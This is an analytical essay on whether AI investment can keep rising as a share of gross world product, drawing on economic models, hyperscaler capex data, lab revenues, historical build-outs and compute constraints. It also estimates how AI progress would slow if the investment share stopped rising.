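AI investment could plausibly rise from 0.8 per cent of GWP in 2026 to about 2 per cent by 2030. The share could stay far above 2 per cent only if AI took over a large part of the world's paid work, because the equipment would have to earn many trillions of dollars a year. Limits on lending, chip production or power supply could stop the rise sooner.

### What AI might be worth

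Companies invest in AI when they expect the equipment to earn more than it costs. Employers worldwide pay about $50 trillion a year for people's work, and AI might do much of that work, so the possible reward is very large. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) argues that a reward this large can justify enormous spending in advance. For example, if AI would eventually earn $10 trillion a year, getting there one year sooner is worth roughly $10 trillion.

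*GATE* applies this logic to the whole world economy. An imaginary planner decides each year how much output people consume and how much goes into compute, AI research or ordinary capital such as factories. More compute and better algorithms let AI do more kinds of work, which raises output, and the planner can reinvest part of the increase. The planner wants people to consume as much as possible over time, with later consumption counting for less. Building very fast costs extra, so the planner spreads the investment out.

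In this model, investment in compute could pass 10 per cent of world GDP, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI published the model in March 2025. Most of the spending comes years before the benefits, because the planner knows what AI will be able to do later.

With the model's default settings, AI investment is even higher, at $25 trillion in 2025, or 24 per cent of GWP. The hyperscalers' actual capex that year was $416 billion, a sixtieth as much. Potlogea and Ho tried to narrow the gap with two changes. When they assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, first-year investment barely changed. When they also had the model's planner assume a 50 per cent chance that AI could never do more than 30 per cent of tasks, investment fell to about 15 per cent of GWP, still far above actual spending.

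Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why the gap is so large. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or may doubt that robots will be cheap enough for physical work. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. It predicted that the world economy would grow by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho think extremely unlikely. The *GATE* paper adds that the model has no competing companies and doesn't explicitly include limits on electricity or chip factories.

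*GATE* leaves out competition, which probably matters a lot. Its planner counts every benefit to everyone, but a company counts only what it can charge for, and competition between labs leaves much of the benefit with customers. The paper gives a reason to think that a share of 10 per cent could be worthwhile for the world if AI can do most work, but no reason to expect companies to spend that much.

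### What companies' spending implies

We can also use companies' spending to infer what they expect in return. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) does this for the five hyperscalers.

The five companies spent $155 billion on capex in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the 2022 spending only made up for this loss. The companies would then have owned $620 billion of equipment (155 ÷ 0.25). In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity. If productivity rises m-fold, the companies want m times as much equipment, and their total investment from 2024 to 2027 should be:

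investment ÷ 620 = 0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75 × m

The first term replaces the value lost in the first year. The second enlarges the stock of equipment, and the third replaces a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Actual and forecast capex for the four years totals $2,452 billion, which gives an m of 2.69. The companies are therefore investing as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive.

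The method assumes that the companies are right on average. Wachter and Wachter describe two ways they could be wrong. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as they were with fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or each company may be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. The implied jump remains even when each company is treated as the sole winner, with estimates ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Wachter and Wachter write that the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the productivity gains never arrive.

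Investment after 2027 depends on whether productivity jumps again. Wachter and Wachter allow for another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, each with a probability of 50 per cent. They chose that figure to represent maximum uncertainty, so it isn't a forecast. The last column compares the resulting investment with GWP in 2026.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | AI investment per year afterwards | Share of 2026 GWP |
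|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion | 0.3% |
| One | 50% | $1,186 billion | 0.9% |
| Two | 25% | $3,192 billion | 2.5% |

These amounts cover only the replacement of worn-out equipment, which is all companies need to buy once they own as much as they want. Investment would be higher while they were still expanding. In the first row, AI is as productive as companies now seem to expect, yet investment still ends up about two-fifths below the $755 billion that the model uses for 2026. The share can therefore fall without a crash or disappointment, and it keeps rising only if AI keeps improving enough to make still more equipment worthwhile.

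### What AI earns so far

Wachter and Wachter's assumptions also allow a rough estimate of how much AI has to earn. They assume that investors require a 15 per cent return. With equipment losing 25 per cent of its value each year to wear and obsolescence, every $100 of equipment must earn $40 a year after running costs. A company that invests $100 every year eventually owns $400 of equipment, because the $100 it adds each year then only replaces the value lost. That $400 of equipment must earn $160 a year. So AI investment of $1 trillion a year can continue indefinitely only if AI earns about $1.6 trillion a year after running costs.

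Sales of generative AI, which produces text, code and images, are approaching $200 billion a year (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). That is an eighth of what the test requires, even before subtracting running costs. The comparison is a little harsh, because the sales figure leaves out the money AI earns by choosing advertisements, and companies don't yet own $4 trillion of AI equipment. But even the $1.8 trillion that Goldman Sachs thinks companies will have invested since 2022 would need to earn about $700 billion a year.

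Revenue is growing fast enough that this gap could close soon. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Their reported revenue for the third quarter, $10 billion and $17 billion, works out at $108 billion a year. Sales of generative AI would reach $1.6 trillion in a little under two years if they tripled each year, or in three years if they doubled each year.

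The combined figure is somewhat too high because Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when customers buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own part. Growth may have slowed during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

You and Bye offer two explanations for the surge. Coding agents may have become good enough to sell widely in late 2025, much as ChatGPT did in 2022, and growth may settle down once most programmers use them. Alternatively, each new level of ability may open another market. They point out that revenue would keep growing for a while even if AI stopped improving, because many potential customers haven't adopted it yet. But the labs' revenue can't keep tripling for long, because in six years it would be about the size of today's world economy.

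Jessica Wachter thinks worries about the spending are probably overblown, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*. She reasons that the labs' revenue shows people will pay for AI, and that the labs are the hyperscalers' customers. But OpenAI's costs in the third quarter were about twice its revenue, so investors still fund some of its compute.

The hyperscalers' expected profits also leave little room for disappointment. LPL Financial (2026), a broker, calculates from analysts' forecasts that a typical hyperscaler's cloud business would earn a return in the mid-teens, about what Wachter and Wachter assume investors require. The business would have to increase its revenue by more than 30 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030 to earn that return.

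### Railways, electricity and telecoms

Earlier building booms show how much of an economy private investors have been willing to commit to one technology. The figures are rough, and most are for the United States.

Railways were the largest of these technology booms. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts railway spending at 6 per cent of US GDP in 1870, and the analyst Paul Kedrosky gives the same figure, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Kedrosky puts the telecoms peak at 1 per cent, while Wachter and Wachter put it at 1.5 per cent. Slok's *AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (2026) gives 1.2 per cent for telecoms in 2000 and 6.6 per cent for housing in 2005.

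The figure for electricity is the least certain. The news site Aigazine gives 4 per cent for the 1920s, but the economics newsletter Apricitas finds that the AI boom had already far exceeded the peak of the electricity build-out by early 2026, when AI investment was below 2 per cent of US GDP. Both can be right only if they count different things, and the higher figure may include much more than power stations and lines.

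| Build-out in the US | Peak share of US GDP | Peak | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 6% | 1870 | A crash in 1873, then four more decades of building |
| Electricity | Under 2% to 4% | 1920s | The Depression, and a slow spread through industry |
| Interstate highways | 2% | 1964 | Roads took traffic from the railways |
| Telecoms | 1–1.5% | 2000 | Investment collapsed and a mild recession began |
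| Housing | 6.6% | 2005 | The financial crisis of 2008 |
| AI | 1.8% | 2026 so far | – |

American companies laid 33,000 miles of railway track between 1868 and 1871, much of it in remote areas. In Fortune (2026), the historian Liaquat Ahamed treats the crash that followed as a warning for AI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) attributes the railway bubble to overbuilding, debt and land speculation, and adds that such infrastructure can benefit society even when its investors overpay. The network kept growing after the crash, from 164,000 miles in 1890 to a peak of 254,000 in 1916. About 63 per cent of that has since gone, mostly because of competition from cars and lorries, according to Wachter and Wachter.

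Telecoms investors fared worse. By 2002 investment had collapsed, and only 2.7 per cent of fibre-optic lines were in use. The cables later carried the modern internet, but the original investors gained little from it.

AI equipment is much less durable than track or cable. If Wachter and Wachter are right that it loses a quarter of its value each year, the chips left after a crash would soon be out of date. Companies would have to spend again within a few years just to maintain capacity. That makes an AI boom more expensive to sustain than a railway boom of the same size.

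Investment in earlier technologies of this importance peaked at 2 to 5 per cent of GDP. Goldman Sachs finds this reassuring because it expects US AI investment to reach only 2.8 per cent in 2028. But Vanguard found that AI investment's share of GDP rose by about 1.1 percentage points in under four years, generally more steeply than in the four earlier investment cycles it compared.

These national peaks are also a limited guide to the world share. If US investment in AI rose to the railway level of 6 per cent of GDP and the rest of the world kept investing about $440 billion a year, the total would be $2.4 trillion, or 1.9 per cent of GWP. For the world share to reach 5 per cent, countries would on average have to invest nearly as large a share of GDP in AI as the US once invested in railways.

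Economies can redirect a much larger share of output than this when governments require it. The US spent 37.8 per cent of its GDP on the Second World War in 1944, according to Tunguz. But private investors have to expect a profit, so wartime shares are weak evidence of how much they would invest in AI.

### Can companies raise the money?

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for AI mostly from their own profits. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the companies in the S&P 500 share index held cash worth 3.3 times their annual capex in 2021, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. They have been drawing down that cash since, partly to build data centres. S&P Global sees the main risk as companies moving from cash to debt before the investment has proved profitable. In past cycles, it says, investment kept rising even as credit tightened, and fell once the expected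 return no longer covered the cost of borrowing.

Meta spent $31.1 billion on capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 and had only $784 million of cash left over, according to Fitzgerald. UBS, a Swiss bank, reported in October that demand for the big technology companies' bonds had weakened, according to The Tribune. Investors expected the companies to have spare cash again in 2028, provided AI services brought in enough revenue.

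*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one analyst expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate. The spending figure looks low, since the four companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone and expect to spend more in 2027. Unless their profits also beat the forecast, they will have to borrow more than $600 billion.

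The labs have far less cash than the hyperscalers, so they are a better test of how willing lenders are to finance AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the programme.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, must cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest. The other $4.5 billion of the loans, which is unprotected and repaid last, pays 8.5 per cent.

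The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, and lenders provided it before the buildings existed. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' compute. The unprotected $4.5 billion is good evidence for this, because those lenders were willing to rely on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips. But that is only about a tenth of the total, and most of the rest depends on two suppliers who profit when Anthropic buys more. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, compared with a little over one gigawatt in this deal. If Broadcom backed all of it on the same terms, it could be liable for more than $500 billion, and lenders would have to consider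 whether it could pay.

Some people in the industry already see capital as the main bottleneck. The Information estimates that meeting demand for data centres in 2030 could take nearly $7 trillion. Disagreement over whether capital is the bottleneck is partly about scale and timing. Lenders found $50 billion, or 0.04 per cent of gross world product (GWP), for one strong borrower with powerful backers. Investing 5 per cent of GWP would require $6.3 trillion in a single year.

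### Construction times and the 2025 forecast

A company that has the money may still have to wait. In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that growth in compute would soon slow because bigger projects take longer. It estimated how long it takes to go from planning a project to using the result, for different amounts of investment by one lab.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
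| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. Epoch also expected investors to expand in steps, waiting for the results of each before paying for the next, because a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if it failed. Longer projects would then mean longer waits between steps. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have had $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch thought longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

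Spending growth has so far sped up, not slowed as Epoch forecast. Epoch took its 2.2-fold growth rate from OpenAI's annual compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Another year at that rate would have brought it to $29 billion, but OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster still, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Hyperscaler capex growth has also risen, from 56 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2025 and 87 per cent in 2026.

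The forecast probably failed because investors committed money to the next round of data centres while the last was still under construction. The labs also rented existing chips, which takes no construction time.

But the lead times are real, and companies pay for computing capacity before they can use it. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimate that at least half of what Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend in 2026 will produce working capacity only in 2027 or later, according to Bug's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW*. They put the figure for Google at about 10 per cent. Epoch AI found that growth in new computing power has slowed since 2023. Long lead times can therefore slow the growth of compute while the investment share keeps rising, because companies pay further in advance.

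This makes the forecast hard to dismiss altogether. No lab yet owns $300 billion of compute, the level at which Epoch expected labs to need new chip factories. If they do need them, a decision to expand in 2027 would not bring more chips until 2031 or 2032.

### Chips, power and permits

Chip supply should be sufficient for training runs to keep growing until about 2030. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers could by then supply enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29 operations, about 1,800 times the estimated size of Grok 4's. That is close to what fivefold growth a year would require. The estimate was highly uncertain, with the supply of chips available for training ranging from the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s.

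A chip shortage wouldn't necessarily lower the investment share. If factories are full, buyers bid up the price, and companies may spend more for the same compute. The share falls only if the shortage keeps them from spending what they planned, as when late deliveries led Microsoft to cut its 2026 spending plan.

Power supply is harder to expand quickly than chip supply. The fund manager Janus Henderson reports that the four largest hyperscalers are short of chips, power and grid connections. Morgan Stanley expects the four to add as much as 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Amazon's cloud business, the largest of the four, probably added only about 5 gigawatts in its first 18 years.

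Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, AI investment of 5 per cent of GWP would pay for about 126 gigawatts a year, or four-fifths of the 156 gigawatts that McKinsey expects the world's data centres to need in total by 2030. That capacity would need electricity, and large American power plants have usually taken two to six years to build.

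Permits can add more years. Environmental reviews by the US government took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now. Residents who oppose a data centre can also delay its permits. Companies can often build somewhere else, so opposition in a few places mainly affects where data centres go. It would limit how much is built overall only if it spread to most of the places with spare power.

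### What analysts expect

Analysts expect hyperscaler capex to grow little after it passes $1 trillion. The consensus in Vanguard's series is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. S&P Global reports a consensus of $5.3 trillion in cumulative capex by 2030, which matches the sum of Vanguard's figures for 2026 to 2030.

In these forecasts, the share starts to fall before the decade ends. If GWP keeps growing by 5.6 per cent a year, as it has since 2023, hyperscaler capex would fall from 0.82 per cent of GWP in 2027 to 0.76 per cent in 2030. UBS thinks growth in spending could peak in 2027.

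In June, Goldman Sachs similarly forecast about $7.6 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure worldwide from 2026 to 2031, according to Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026). That averages just under 0.9 per cent of GWP, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.3 and 1.4 per cent that Goldman's economists forecast two months later for 2027 and 2028. Both can be right only if investment falls to about $1 trillion a year after 2028, so the June figure is probably out of date or uses a narrower definition.

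Past forecasts of this kind have been far too low. Mint reports an analysis by the financial magazine Barron's of analysts' consensus estimates for each hyperscaler's 2027 capex. The estimates have risen by an average of 183 per cent since they were first published, compared with a usual revision of 33 per cent over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion, and the smallest increase, for Microsoft, was 78 per cent.

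If analysts raise their 2030 forecast by the usual 33 per cent, hyperscaler capex would be $1.6 trillion that year, or 1 per cent of GWP. If they raise it by 183 per cent, it would be $3.4 trillion, or 2.2 per cent. Some other forecasters already expect more spending than analysts do. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce had recently raised its growth forecast for that year from 50 to 60 per cent.

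People who expected an early end to the growth in compute have done no better. In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that AI could no longer rely on ever more computing power and that researchers would need other approaches. It thought better hardware and algorithms would help but probably wouldn't fully make up for slower growth in compute. Since then, hyperscaler capex has risen almost fivefold, and the largest training runs have kept growing. CSET was partly right about methods, because the small training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models show how far better algorithms can go. But Anthropic was also multiplying its spending on compute.

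These failures are a reason to doubt the consensus forecast of a plateau. They don't show that spending will keep growing at the same pace, because every boom in the table above also looked set to continue before it ended.

### When the share would reach 2, 5 and 10 per cent

The table shows the first year in which AI investment would reach each share of GWP if it grew by 70, 40 or 20 per cent a year from $1.02 trillion in 2026. It assumes that GWP keeps growing by 5.6 per cent a year, before adjusting for inflation. Growth of 70 per cent is the trend in hyperscaler capex since 2023, 40 per cent is close to its average since 2015, and 20 per cent would be a sharp slowdown. The last column applies the earlier test that AI must earn 1.6 times the yearly investment to sustain it.

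| Share of GWP | Investment at 2026 GWP | 70% growth | 40% growth | 20% growth | Yearly earnings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.5 trillion | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | $4 trillion |
| 5% | $6.3 trillion | 2030 | 2033 | 2041 | $10 trillion |
| 10% | $12.6 trillion | 2032 | 2035 | 2046 | $20 trillion |

At the recent pace, the share would pass the top of Goldman's historical range by 2030 and reach *GATE*'s 10 per cent two years later. By then, investors would have to believe that AI could soon earn $20 trillion a year, two-fifths of what the world now pays its workers.

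Whether they could believe this depends mostly on revenue. If generative AI sales tripled every year from $200 billion, they would reach $4 trillion in 2029 and $20 trillion before the end of 2030, so even 70 per cent growth in investment might pay off. If sales doubled every year, they would reach $4 trillion only around the end of 2030. That could support investment growth of about 40 per cent. At 70 per cent growth, investment would have passed 5 per cent of GWP by then, and sales would be less than half of what was needed for it to pay off. These comparisons overstate AI's earnings because they count all sales as earnings, without subtracting running costs.

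Reaching a share of 2 per cent by about 2030 requires only that AI sales keep doubling for four more years and that lenders and power companies supply enough money and electricity. A lasting share of 5 per cent would need AI to do work worth at least a fifth of the world's wage bill. If AI did that much, the world economy might also grow faster, which would make the same spending a smaller share of it.

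## What happens to AI progress if the share stops rising?

If AI investment stopped rising as a share of the world economy, AI progress would probably slow within a few years to between a quarter and two-thirds of its present pace. To prevent that, AI systems would have to roughly double the pace of algorithmic progress.

### Compute at a constant share

If the share stays constant, AI spending grows only as fast as GWP, about 3 per cent a year after inflation. Compute per dollar improves about 1.43-fold a year, so total compute grows 1.47-fold a year (1.03 × 1.43). The table compares this with recent growth, measured in doublings.

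| Kind of compute | Growth per year now | Growth at a constant share | Pace compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | 5× | 1.47× | 24% |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4.3× | 1.47× | 26% |
| New AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5× | 1.47× | 42% |

A tenfold increase in frontier training compute would take six years instead of 17 months. If AI progress is proportional to growth in compute, it would slow to about a quarter of its present pace. The time horizon of the best models, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, would then double every 29 months.

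Part of this slowdown may happen even while spending keeps rising. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast with Jaime Sevilla, Yafah Edelman expected growth in training compute to fall from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold once training runs stopped getting longer.

The effect of a constant share would also be gradual, because chips keep working after a company has bought them. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, yearly purchases then grow only 1.47-fold a year, and nobody retires any chips. The stock would still grow by 88 per cent in the first year, 69 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the third.

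### Is progress proportional to compute?

The calculation above assumed that progress is proportional to growth in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives this relationship from a model of how labs improve AI.

In their model, a system's time horizon depends only on effective training compute. Algorithms improve according to the law of idea production, but experiment compute is the only research input. Researchers' labour has no effect, on the grounds that compute may be the main bottleneck. Labs also divide their R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so both grow at the same rate, g. After a settling-in period, the growth rate of time horizons is:

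horizon growth = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and algorithms stay the same. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents bigger training runs, and λ ÷ β (the returns to research) represents the better algorithms that come from more experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and take λ ÷ β to be about 0.95, so the two together multiply g by 0.89. A lab with ten times as much R&D compute could then build AI with a time horizon about 7.7 times as long. A factor of 2.8 would come from bigger training runs and a factor of 2.7 from better algorithms.

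The forecast works only if ε stays constant. The evidence for this is that time horizons and R&D compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. If both growth rates were constant, ε must have been constant too, and halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons. If the calculation also includes researchers, and OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the growth of time horizons would fall slightly less, by about 45 per cent.

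They also tested ε on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so differences in ability come mostly from compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

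If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well over a roughly ten-thousandfold range of compute, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit. The largest models did slightly worse than predicted, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the large ones with too little text for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, which raised R² to 0.949.

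This is reasonable evidence that bigger training runs lengthen time horizons in a regular way, although it comes from only two model families. But AI models within a family share the same algorithms, so the test can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute. That dependence is the disputed part of the model, and algorithmic progress supplies almost half of the growth in time horizons. The model also assumes that extra research labour, whether from people or AI systems, has no effect, which rules out self-sustaining AI research from the start.

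### The forecast and the position in 2026

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

AI would then reach one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it would reach them seven years later than on the old trend. This second delay is longer because AI reaches the 80 per cent milestone later, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after compute growth slows.

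The delays could be even longer if extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains. A curve with that shape fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. With that curve, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability grows from two years to seven.

OpenAI's spending had not slowed by 2026. If its compute spending tripled in each of the next two years, from the $50 billion planned for 2026, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 alone. That exceeds the $350 billion in computing costs in the headline of The Information's article, so OpenAI will have to slow down or spend far more than it projected in 2025.

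Time horizons have grown faster than the old trend of doubling every seven months. GPT-5 had a time horizon of three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reached roughly 16 hours (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). Had the old trend continued from GPT-5, the time horizon would have been less than seven hours by then. The recent figures are very uncertain because the best models can now do some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

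*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* counts one month of work as 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. AI's time horizon would reach 167 hours in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in mid-2027 if it doubled every four months, as it has since 2024. Both dates are before or around the start of the forecast slowdown, so most of the four-year delay for this milestone would disappear.

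Reliable month-long work is much further off. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was nearly five hours at 50 per cent reliability but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Getting from 27 minutes to a month takes 8.5 doublings, which would last until late 2030 if each took seven months, or until autumn 2028 if each took four. A slowdown starting in 2028 could therefore still delay reliable month-long work by years, and by more if Naam is right that AI's time horizons are growing more slowly on real work inside companies than on benchmarks.

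Progress made before a slowdown also saves more time than it seems to. On the old trend, time horizons double every seven months. If doublings later take 29 months, one extra doubling before the slowdown brings every later milestone forward by 29 months.

### A few years of rapid scaling

Vladimir Nesov also expected a slowdown towards the end of the decade because of the cost of the largest training systems. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022. OpenAI was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips at a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. That is about 160 times as much computing power in four years, or 3.55-fold growth a year.

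The cost of such systems was rising 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, one would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought companies probably couldn't afford unless AI had become far more capable. Once budgets stopped rising, computing power would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.4-fold a year. The computing power of training systems would grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

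People who replied to Nesov suggested the slowdown might be milder. If demand grew more slowly, Nvidia might have to accept lower profits, and chips would get cheaper. Nesov calculated that this would save at most 2.8 of the 22 years, because profit margins can fall only once. Another commenter expected chip factories to keep expanding, so that computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year. The slowdown would then be 2.8-fold instead of Nesov's 3.7-fold.

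The spending limit now looks too low. Hyperscaler capex is already about $777 billion in 2026, although that pays for many data centres. If AI investment reached 2 per cent of GWP in 2030, a $770 billion training system would take about a quarter of that investment. Companies would be reluctant to put so much into one system, but they could afford one costing well above $140 billion.

Nesov also expected labs to run short of text. A training run on the 2028 system could need 1,400 trillion tokens, so a lab with 100 trillion would have to train on each one 14 times. He also doubted that reinforcement learning did much more than draw out abilities a model already had. Later progress has weakened both points. Reasoning models kept improving, and Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some training runs less than 1/500 the size of the one Nesov projected for 2028.

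Considering the same kind of slowdown, Carl Shulman argued in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview that the chance of human-level AI is concentrated in the years when companies are rapidly scaling up. Nobody knows how much compute human-level AI needs, but it should be somewhere between the tiny amounts used in early AI research and the enormous amount needed to repeat evolution by brute force. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to be enough, the chance of success in a given year depends on how many of those steps labs cover that year.

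Suppose ten such steps remain, each with a 10 per cent chance. If training compute grows fivefold a year, labs cross 0.7 of a step each year, so the yearly chance is 7 per cent. If it grows 1.47-fold a year, they cross 0.17 of a step, and the chance falls to 1.7 per cent.

Shulman expected the current scale-up to cross about half of the remaining range in roughly ten years. If that didn't produce human-level AI, further scaling would depend on the "slow grind" of economic and population growth. He pointed out that the supply of physicists and other scientists who have been moving into AI runs out too.

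The argument is persuasive about timing if compute limits AI progress. It is weaker if labs mainly need new methods, since these can arrive even in a year when compute hardly grows.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, followed similar reasoning. It used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute would be needed for AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double about every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. She based that ceiling partly on US spending on the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project.

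At that rate, spending would have reached the ceiling in the early 2040s. Cotra also set limits on how far chips and algorithms could improve. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* points out that once chips and algorithms reached those limits, the only gains left in the model came from GDP growth.

Cotra's figure for 2025 was very close, since Grok 4's training run probably cost about $1.1 billion at rental prices. But the cost of frontier runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year. A lab that continued the trend would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, now about $330 billion, around 2030.

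Cotra's biggest mistake was about algorithms. She expected them to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, and had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected, and her central date of about 2050 now looks some 20 years too late.

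That mistake could make a forecast of a plateau badly wrong about progress, even if the spending forecast was correct. If the share stopped rising and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, those improvements would supply about three-quarters of the remaining growth in effective compute.

### What could replace the extra money

Labs could take over the rest of the world's AI chips, which would give the five biggest about 2.6 times as much compute. They could also put half of their R&D compute into final training runs, which would make those runs five times as large. Edelman noted that labs often train on only part of a cluster and could use all of it instead.

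If labs stopped serving customers and moved those chips to training, along with most of the chips used for experiments, they could make training runs 13 times as large. But if the supply of compute grew 1.47-fold a year, the share used for training would have to grow 3.4-fold a year to keep training compute growing fivefold. Labs could keep that up for about two years.

Better algorithms could keep progress going for longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on time horizons, predicts that limits on compute would slow the growth of these horizons only "somewhat", because labs would invest more in algorithms instead. The table compares today's growth in effective compute with its growth at a constant investment share, assuming algorithms now improve threefold or sixfold a year.

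| Algorithmic progress after the share stops rising | If algorithms now gain 3× a year | If algorithms now gain 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slows as much as compute does | 24% | 24% |
| Runs at half its present speed | 35% | 38% |
| Keeps its present speed | 55% | 64% |
| Doubles in speed | 95% | 117% |

Even if algorithmic progress didn't depend on rising budgets, overall progress would fall to about 55 to 64 per cent of its present pace. In practice, it would probably start near the third row and move towards the second as ideas got harder to find. One person replying to Nesov guessed, with low confidence, that the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if labs stopped adding compute and staff. Holding the share constant would be a milder change, because compute would still grow by nearly half each year.

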